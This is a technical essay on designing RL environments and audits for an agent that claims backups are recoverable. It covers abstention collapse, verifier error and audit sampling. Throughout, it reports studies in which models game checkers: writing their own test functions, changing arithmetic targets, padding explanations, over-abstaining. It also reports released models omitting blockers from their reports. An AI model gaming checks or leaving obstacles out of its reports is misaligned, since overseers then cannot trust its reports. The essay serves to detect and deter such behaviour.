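Here *p̃* is the success rate, weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both answers. *W*ₜ measures how undecided the model is across the buggy programs, and *W*ₒ does the same for the correct ones. *c* is the number of points the model loses for calling a correct program buggy, and *s* measures how much learning from correct programs changes the answers on buggy ones. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct programs, *W*ₒ shrinks, κ falls, and the run can reverse direction. For the coding model, 1 + κ started at a value equivalent to a *pr*/*b* of about 2.1.

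In the shop, tasks with no working backup would correspond to the correct programs. They teach the agent to write "I cannot vouch for it", and at first the agent may also write this about sound backups. If coverage falls to zero by step 30, the run might still recover, or it might not. The ratio, measured on the current model, is better evidence than the early trend for deciding whether to abandon the run.

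Removing the tasks that cause the dip is a poor solution. When trained only on buggy programs at a ratio of 1.25, the coding model called 92% of them buggy by step 10. By step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding the checked answer too much has a similar effect. The researchers calculated an upper limit on the ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both coding models, above which the reward also pushes them to call correct programs "buggy". At a ratio of 3, the two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. A shop agent rewarded too much for saying that backups work might likewise start saying so about backups that don't.

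Training can start with a generous reward and become stricter. On harder logic puzzles, the researchers first trained a model by rewarding only valid proofs, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then lowered the reward to a level at which the original model's ratio was 0.92 but the improved model's was 1.07. In three runs, the improved model kept giving the checked answer on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%.

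#### The abstention experiment

The arithmetic experiment is the closest match to an agent that declines to vouch for a backup, and one of its runs has nearly the same numbers as the shop. The untrained model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, which puts the threshold at λ = 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it with penalties above and below that value.

| Penalty λ | Success rate needed | Result after 100 steps |
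|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | Abstains on 1% and 3% of problems in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | Abstains on 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | Abstains on 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | Abstains on at least 99% in two runs |

At 2.9, abstaining brought more reward than answering at first, but the model's success rate passed 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering. At 9.4, its success rate reached only 77% and 80%, and it eventually abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

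This seems to conflict with the near-total silence that Che and colleagues found within ten steps, but in their experiment the model's ability barely changed and many of the questions were too hard for it. A shop agent that can improve its backups is in a better position than one whose tasks include many backups it can't fix.

The dip and the upper limit haven't been shown for abstention, because every arithmetic problem had an answer and "I don't know" was never the best possible reply. Most of the results near the thresholds come from one or two runs. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the spread. They calculated that dividing would lower the threshold on the easier logic puzzles to a ratio of about 0.77, but didn't train a model that way.

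As with the silent question-answering models, collapse didn't erase the information inside the model. On the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still separate the two kinds of puzzle in the collapsed models. Given a random pair with one puzzle of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. An agent that won't claim a backup works may therefore still have good internal evidence that it does.

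### Penalizing needless abstention

Designers can penalize a model for abstaining if they know the question has an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" scored 0.3, and the model received another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing.

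Without the −1 penalty, the model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions. With the penalty, it abstained on 20.4%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 46.1% to 57.2%. But it also abstained less often on unanswerable questions, where abstaining was correct, with the rate falling from 82.4% to 68.1%.

For backups, the best part of this design is that it rewards a specific explanation. An agent would earn full marks for saying "I can't vouch for the invoices because the dump covers only the database", but less than a third of the marks for "I can't guarantee recovery". Liang and colleagues used a language model to compare each explanation with a reference answer. If the gap in the backup were planted, the correct explanation would be known in advance.

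The other half of the reward needs changing, because it penalizes a wrong answer less than an unnecessary "I don't know". In the shop, that would teach an unsure agent to guess, and a false claim about a backup can do more harm than an unhelpful answer.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied agents that search for information before they answer. This setup is closer to the shop's because abstaining saves the agent several steps of work. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When refusing earned nothing, an agent trained from scratch refused 1.7% of questions. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right. Agents that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples didn't start refusing nearly everything. With a refusal reward of 0.2, they refused 23.9% of questions.

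Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the refusal reward to each question and to the agent's current behaviour. They estimated the agent's success rate *p* on each question beforehand and set the basic reward for refusing at 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, refusing earns more reward on average than searching when *p* is below 50%; with γ = 0.2, it does so only when *p* is below about 25%. The refusal reward then falls, to as low as −1, if the agent refuses more often across a batch of questions than its success rates justify, and rises if the agent refuses too rarely.

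With γ = 0.2 and the prior search training, the agent refused 19.2% of questions. It was right on 66.2% of those it answered, compared with 55.9% for an agent that earned nothing for refusing, and its share of correct answers over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. This is a good trade-off, but the batch adjustment counts refusals without checking which ones were justified. An agent in the shop could therefore refuse to vouch for the right number of backups but choose the wrong ones.

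### Five remedies and their loopholes

Several changes to the training environment would give an agent less reason to avoid making claims. The agent could still get around each of them with vague wording or unnecessary warnings, as the table shows for the shop.

| Remedy | Vague wording | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| A required claim field | "Recoverable in principle" | "Recoverable, but verify first" for every item |
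| A probability for every item | 70% for every backup | 95% in the field, then prose that says the restore may fail |
| Tasks with known good backups | "A copy appears to exist" | A correct claim followed by a list of imaginary risks |
| A coverage target | "Some orders are recoverable", which fills the quota | Warnings about cache files, which also fill the quota |
| Scoring an omission as a prediction | A sentence that mentions the invoices but predicts nothing | A warning about every item, so that nothing counts as omitted |

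Requiring the agent to fill in a claim field doesn't remove the incentive to abstain. If the field has a "can't tell" option, the agent can select it every time. Without that option, an agent that can't tell has to guess.

Having the agent give **a probability for every item** avoids this choice. Che and colleagues recommend this to prevent collapse. In training, their model answers every question and states its confidence. It earns a reward for a correct answer plus the Brier reward for its confidence. The system abstains only in deployment, where it can withhold answers below a chosen confidence level. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in one run.

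The confidence in these results came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, and the researchers didn't test confidence that a model states in words. The scoring also has to distinguish between low probabilities. When the researchers gave every confidence below the threshold the same score in a simulation, the scoring no longer rewarded the model for correcting low values, and its confidence drifted up to the threshold. So the shop's designers shouldn't treat every confidence below 75% as "can't tell" during training.

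The Brier reward also does little to discourage an agent from stating the same average probability for every backup. An agent that says 70% for each of the shop's backups earns 0.79 on average, while one that says 90% for the good ones and 40% for the poor ones earns 0.85. The extra 0.06 points may be too small to justify the effort of checking. The designers can detect uniform answers by comparing the agent's average probability for backups that restored with its average for those that failed. The average for failed backups should be clearly lower.

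**Tasks with known good backups** are clear cases in which abstention is wrong. Designers can include a working dump, give the agent the time and access to test it, and penalize the agent for not saying that the dump works. If the agent can't test the dump, the penalty only teaches it to guess. As with the trash folder, the designers also need paired tasks in which the dump looks the same but is broken.

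Known good backups also let the environment measure needless warnings. If an agent warns that the dump may be corrupt and the dump restores perfectly, the warning was a false alarm. One false alarm isn't a fault, since a backup with a 10% chance of failure deserves a mention. But an agent that warns about 100 sound backups in the same words gives the owner no information. If the agent has to give a probability with each warning, the environment can score the warning like any other claim. It can't do this for a warning about a disk failure that the restore didn't simulate.

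**Coverage targets** work best as a measurement. Rewarding the shop's agent for reaching 80% coverage would push it to vouch for at least some of its poor backups, unless it could show that they were unrecoverable, which is hard to verify. Counting only items on the fixed checklist stops the agent from meeting the target with claims about cache files.

Coverage also needs to stay separate from accuracy. Zhang and colleagues combine them in a score called RA-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of given answers that are right and the share of all questions answered correctly. In the shop, an agent that vouches only for the good backups makes 54 true claims and 6 false ones across 100 tasks, for an RA-F1 of 67.5%. An agent that vouches for everything makes 70 true claims and 30 false ones, and gets a higher RA-F1 of 70% despite making five times as many false claims.

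**Scoring an omission as a prediction** works only with a suitable default prediction. If silence about the invoices counts as "not recoverable", an agent that destroys them and says nothing gets a perfect accuracy score. Counting silence as "certainly recoverable" is closer to how the owner would read a report that says the cleanup went well. For a backup that works 70% of the time, an agent would then average 0.7 points under the Brier reward by staying silent and 0.79 by stating 70%.

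A stricter rule would give every omission 0 points, whatever the restore shows. The agent would then never gain by leaving an item out, but it could write 50% beside every item and earn 0.75 points for each without looking at any backups. The separate reward for working backups doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the report, but the comparison between sound and failed backups exposes it.

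None of these remedies controls the prose around the fields, and the language model that checks it for contradictions may give hedged wording too much credit. Che and colleagues calculate that the scoring rule's guarantee of rewarding honest probabilities weakens roughly in proportion to how often a judge gives credit to hedged answers. It is safer to let the judge only deduct points, including for a warning that doesn't match the stated probability.

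### Omissions in GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, called "Blocker Deception".

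So a model can behave better and still leave more out of its reports. Measuring improper actions wouldn't have revealed the change, and neither would checking the models' statements, since each could be true. The tests covered obstacles in general, so they don't show how often these models fail to report gaps in backups. But an agent faces much the same kind of obstacle when its backup skips a folder that it lacks permission to read.

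OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. This takes little work, so the shop's designers should try it before they change the reward. They would still need to measure whether it worked. To do so, they could make 20 of the 500 invoices unreadable to the agent's account, let it run the backup, and check whether the report mentions the missing files. The agent's omission rate is the share of those 20 invoices that its report fails to mention. An agent that warned about every folder would have an omission rate of zero, so the designers should also run the same task with all 500 invoices readable and count how often the agent still warns about them.

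## What trial restores cost and when cheaper checks suffice

A trial restore uses machine time and storage. The environment has to copy the sandbox, move the backup's data to where the restore runs, restore it, test the result, and keep the snapshots until the tests finish.

Suppose a training step has 256 tasks with 8 rollouts each, and each of the 2,048 rollouts ends with a claim that needs one restore to check. The times below are made-up figures for a small database like the shop's.

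| Part | Time per restore | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the sandbox | 1 s | Saving memory as well as files |
| Moving data | 4 s | A large backup, or one in distant storage |
| Restoring | 9 s | Rebuilding the database's indexes |
| Testing | 6 s | More rows to compare, more functional tests |
| Keeping storage | No time, but disk space | Waiting a long time before deleting snapshots |

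At 20 seconds each, 2,048 trial restores take about 11.4 machine-hours. Auditing only 10% of the rollouts with a full trial restore takes about 1.1 machine-hours. Faster snapshots would help little, since even DeltaBox, which works in milliseconds, would save at most one second of each 20-second restore. The number of attempts matters more, because three per claim would triple the machine time.

Restores of different rollouts don't depend on one another, so 64 machines could finish all 2,048 in about 11 minutes if they don't slow each other down by reading from the same storage, though the total machine-hours stay the same. Within one restore, copying, moving, loading and testing mostly have to happen in that order, although several processors can compare different tables at once. The environment can also start restoring early rollouts while later ones are still running. But GRPO can't score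 a group until its last result arrives, so one slow restore can delay scoring for the seven that have finished.

If each snapshot holds half a gigabyte of changes, a full step needs about a terabyte of storage. Auditing fewer rollouts can reduce this if the environment picks them at random, because it can pick when it freezes the claim and skip the other snapshots. But if it picks them by comparing results within a group, it has to keep every snapshot until the group finishes.

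Some developers check agents' work without running anything. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) describes test sandboxes as heavy and fragile, and instead trains a model to judge code changes by reasoning about them. The model reaches 72.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, a model judging claims about backups would get more than one in four wrong.

### What each check misses

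Cheap checks are more reliable than such a judge at what they measure, but they measure less than a restore does. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | A failure it misses |
|---|---|
| The file exists | The dump is empty |
| Its size is plausible | The dump is of last month's test database |
| Its checksum matches | The dump was already incomplete when the agent computed the checksum |
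| The archive opens and is readable to the end | The archive never included the invoices |
| A random sample of items matches | One invoice out of 500 is missing |
| A full restore succeeds | The dump is on the same disk as the original, and the test didn't simulate a disk failure |

A matching checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since the checksum was computed. If the agent copies the invoice folder, the environment can compare the checksums of the copies with those of the originals, and a match is strong evidence that the copies are intact. It can't do this for a database dump, because the dump is a new file with no original to match.

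One more quick check would have caught the shop's false claim. The environment has a list of the tables and folders the agent changed, and can compare it with the backup's contents. The invoice folder would be on the list but missing from the backup. This comparison takes a fraction of a second and is probably the most useful check here for the time it takes.

### Checking a random sample

If a fraction *f* of the items is missing, a randomly chosen item is present with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *k* random items include at least one missing item is therefore

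1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the items are missing, checking 459 at random gives a 99% chance of finding a loss, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. A small collection needs fewer checks, because each item found intact leaves the missing ones as a larger share of the rest. If five of the shop's 500 invoices are missing, checking 300 gives the same 99% chance.

Small losses are much harder to find. A sample of 459 orders would miss a single lost order out of 10,000 about 95% of the time. To find a single lost invoice out of 500 with 99% probability, the tester would have to check 495 of them, so checking all 500 would take little extra work.

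The environment has to draw the sample from the reference state. A sample drawn from the dump would leave out the missing invoices, so every item would match. The environment also has to draw the sample after freezing the claim, or the agent could save only the items it expects the test to check.

*Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues, 2026) reports how much time sampling saves on stored files. Checking all 10,000 objects in a local test store took 14.3 seconds, most of it spent downloading them. Checking 100 took about 0.15 seconds. By the formula, checking 100 would find a 1% loss only 63% of the time, but checking 459 would still take under a second at the same rate. Sampling saves less time on a database dump. If the tester has to load the whole dump to read a few rows, sampling shortens only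 the comparison.

### Proofs that stored data still exists

Cryptographers have long studied a similar problem, in which a customer stores a large file with an untrusted company and wants to check that the company still has it without downloading it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) solves this with random sampling. The customer computes a small tag for each block of the file, uploads the blocks and tags, and keeps only a key. Later the customer names some random blocks. The company combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer, which it can't produce without the blocks, and the customer verifies the answer with the key.

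*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer version of that work, uses the same mathematics as above. If the company has damaged 1% of a 10,000-block file, a challenge to 460 random blocks detects the damage more than 99% of the time. Sampling cut the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4. As before, a company that loses only a few blocks will probably pass.

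Proofs of retrievability deal with this weakness by making any damage either repairable or very likely to be detected. In the scheme described in *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007), the customer first adds redundant data to the file with an error-correcting code, which can rebuild a limited number of damaged blocks. The customer then encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it, so the company can't tell which blocks the customer will request. If the company damages a fifth of the file, each requested check block has about a one-in-five chance of revealing it, and requesting a few hundred makes detection almost certain. If the company damages only three bits, the customer probably won't notice but can still recover the whole file.

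In a typical case, Juels and Kaliski's scheme adds only about 15% extra data. In *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage*, Anthoine, Dumas and colleagues (2021) describe a scheme that allows later changes to the file and needs very little extra storage, but the company has to do more work in each audit. Auditing one terabyte took just under five minutes and cost less than eight cents. They also prove that no such scheme can keep both the extra storage and the work per audit very low.

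A training environment rarely needs this cryptography, because it can read its own sandbox directly. Such a proof also wouldn't establish that the shop could recover its data. If the agent uploaded its dump to a storage company, the company could prove that it held every byte of that file, but the invoices would still be gone. Restoring an application also requires the password, a compatible version of the database program, the right permissions, and orders that still point to the right customers. Juels and Kaliski note that the company could also pass the test and then refuse to hand over the file.

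### How training exploits a false pass

A cheap check may wrongly accept only 2% of claims at first, but that share can grow because training changes which claims the agent makes. None of the experiments in the rest of this section tested backups, so applying their results to backups is an inference.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checking program with planted errors. When the program sometimes rejected right answers or made errors at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up nearly as good. Consistent false passes did lasting damage. When the program accepted wrong answers that were close, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed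 by an invented result, and its true score fell to almost zero. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and some runs collapsed even though false passes had been very rare at first.

This suggests that a backup check should err towards rejecting. (Only up to a point, since rejecting sound claims also gives the agent a reason to stop making them.)

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an experiment where the true score could be computed exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action by naming the facts that mattered. One flawed checker rewarded explanations for naming enough facts and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to add unnecessary facts, and in one example it listed eight when only three had determined the decision. Its score from the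 flawed checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. The direction of this effect held when the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, but its size didn't. The padding checker caused a loss of about 0.22 points in the original setup and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repeats. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

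Their most useful suggestion is to test the checker before training anything. They gave each checker pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The padding checker did so 21% of the time. A checker that looked only at the final decision did no better than chance, and in 137 of 150 training steps it gave the model nothing to learn from. The shop's designers could run the same test with the planted backups they already need as controls. A check that the dump exists would score a complete dump and an empty one equally, so it too would do no better than chance at picking the good backup.

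Looking at the training record wouldn't replace such a test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training record containing only the checker's own verdicts can't, in general, reveal false passes, because it looks the same whether the passing answers are right or wrong. In the shop, if the environment only checks that a dump exists, rewards will rise in the same way whether or not the dumps work.

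Moya and colleagues also trained a small model to replace digits in a number, using a checker that read only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing everything. So fully checking a minority of answers can be enough, at least on a task this simple.

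### How often to audit

A standard calculation gives the audit rate that should deter a false claim. Suppose an undetected false claim gains *g* points compared with an honest one, a detected one loses *P*, and the environment audits a fraction *q* of claims. A false claim then gains on average

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qP*

This is negative, so that honesty pays, when

*q* > *g*/(*g* + *P*)

If the gain and the loss are both 1 point, the environment has to audit more than half of the claims. If the loss is 9 points instead, auditing more than 10% is enough. If an audit detects only 80% of the false claims it examines, that 10% threshold rises to 12.5%.

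Under the formula, designers can audit less by raising the penalty, which takes no extra work. But the formula describes somebody who knows the odds and weighs them, whereas GRPO only compares the attempts in a group. Suppose all eight attempts make the same false claim, and audits catch one. The caught attempt scores −1 and the other seven score 1, so the average is 0.75. GRPO discourages the caught attempt by 1.75 and encourages each of the others by 0.25. These adjustments cancel out, and nothing pushes the agent towards honesty because the group has no honest attempt to reinforce. If audits catch all eight, the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing.

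Raising the penalty doesn't help much if GRPO divides scores by their spread, because the division largely cancels the increase. A higher penalty also benefits false claims that the audit missed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* proves that in a group of eight attempts, as the penalty for one caught claim grows, the normalized scores of the other seven each approach +0.35, whether or not those attempts are honest.

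Mixing quick checks with audits also distorts the Brier reward. Suppose the agent's dumps always pass the quick check but restore only 70% of the time. If the environment audits 10% of them with trial restores and counts every other dump as a success, 97% of the dumps count as successes, and the agent earns most by stating 97%. Scoring a stated probability only when the environment has run the restore solves this.

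### Auditing where false passes pay most

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* examines which passing attempts to audit and what score to give those that fail the audit. Each of its two tasks has a reliable full check and a check that takes fewer resources but that a model can trick. In the LeetCode task, the model solves programming problems and can cheat by writing its own test function for the grader to run. In Countdown-Code, it uses arithmetic to reach a target number and can cheat by changing the target. The models had 4 and 3 billion parameters and cheated in about a quarter of their attempts before the 40 steps of training began.

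The recommended method audits whole groups of attempts, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a set share of all passes. A false pass gets more reinforcement when fewer attempts in its group pass, so catching it does more good. If one attempt in eight passes and the rest score 0, the pass scores 0.875 above the group's average, but if seven pass, each scores only 0.125 above it.

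A caught cheat then scores less than an ordinary failure. If a pass scores *a* and a failure scores *b*, a caught cheat scores 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. Suppose two of eight attempts cheat and the others fail, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Without an audit, each cheat scores 0.75 above the average. If caught cheats score 0 like the other failures, all eight scores are equal and the cheating goes unpunished. If they score −1, each is 0.75 below the average, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

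In LeetCode, the researchers compared ways of spending the same budget, a third of all passes, with the same penalty.

| Which passes get the full check | Share of attempts that cheat, last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passes at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% |

The last method also used 53% as many full checks as auditing random groups, because its budget is a share of the passes and shrinks as cheating disappears. In Countdown-Code, it used 28% as many as auditing everything, and accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points. The penalty mattered as much as the choice of what to audit. In a separate LeetCode run that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the cheating rate was 46% when caught cheats received the ordinary failing score and 0.04% when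 they received the lower score.

The deterrence formula mispredicts several of these results. With LeetCode's scores, a false pass gains 3 points and a caught one loses 3, so the formula requires auditing more than 50% of passes. Random audits at 33% failed, as the formula predicts, but auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked at 33% and 20%, though not at 10%. In another test, the loss was raised to 12 points, which lowers the required rate to 20%, yet cheating persisted in both runs with random groups audited at 40%.

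A common statistical correction did worse than the recommended method. It enlarges the penalty for each caught cheat in proportion to how rare audits are, so that the average penalty matches that of a full audit. In Countdown-Code this stopped the cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower, apparently because the updates were noisy. The researchers also tried an adapted form of Moya and colleagues' correction, because the original ruined the model within one step. Cheating rose to 65% in a single run, so the good result on digit replacement may not extend to harder tasks.

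These results may not carry over to backups, because the full checks in the experiments were fast and reliable, whereas a restore is slow and can fail on a sound backup. The researchers also didn't test larger models or find out whether cheating returns after 40 steps. The method relies on many false passes being in groups with few passes. If the shop's agent always leaves a readable dump and claims that it covers everything, all eight attempts pass the cheap check, and the method audits that group last.

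### A policy for the shop

For the 2,048 rollouts, the designers could cover that gap by adding random audits and by running a trial restore every time an agent makes certain kinds of claim.

| Claims | What the environment does | Full restores |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | Runs the cheap checks, including the comparison of contents | 0 |
| 160, from 20 tasks with new or high-value claims | Restores every one | 160 |
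| 1,500 others that pass the cheap checks | Restores 20%, in whole groups, fewest passes first | 300 |
| The 1,200 that remain | Restores a random 5% | 60 |

The 520 restores take 2.9 machine-hours. If the quick checks take half a second per rollout, they add 17 minutes, bringing the total to about 3.2 hours instead of 11.4. The 20% is only a starting point, based on the lowest budget that worked in LeetCode.

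A claim is new if it involves a kind of data or a backup method that the designers haven't yet tested many times. Fixed rules are weakest on new claims. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) found that two simple rules caught every known way of cheating on a record-keeping task, with at most one false alarm in each study. But neither rule covered a new trick that Kezendirane had held back, and a language model usually described the trick correctly but didn't flag it as cheating in any of 25 new cases. A claim has high value if the owner would rely on it before destroying something irreplaceable, such as the only copies of the invoices.

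A claim that fails a quick check needs a trial restore only if the check might be wrong. If the backup file is empty, it can't contain the orders, so no restore is needed. A restore is still needed when one program fails to open an archive, because another program might open it.

The random audits measure how many false claims the other checks miss. If 5% of the remaining claims are false, 60 restores find at least one with 95% probability. If only 1% are false, one training step of 60 restores has a 45% chance of finding one, and ten steps almost certainly will. When a random audit finds a false claim, the environment should run trial restores for the other passing claims in the same group before it updates the model, so that GRPO doesn't reward the same false claim in the group's other attempts.

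When a backup passes the simpler checks but fails a trial restore, the designers should find out why the checks missed the problem. For example, if the agent had backed up a folder of shortcuts to the invoices instead of the files, they could add a check for shortcuts. Until tests on planted backups show that the new check works, they should treat every claim of that kind as new and run a full restore.
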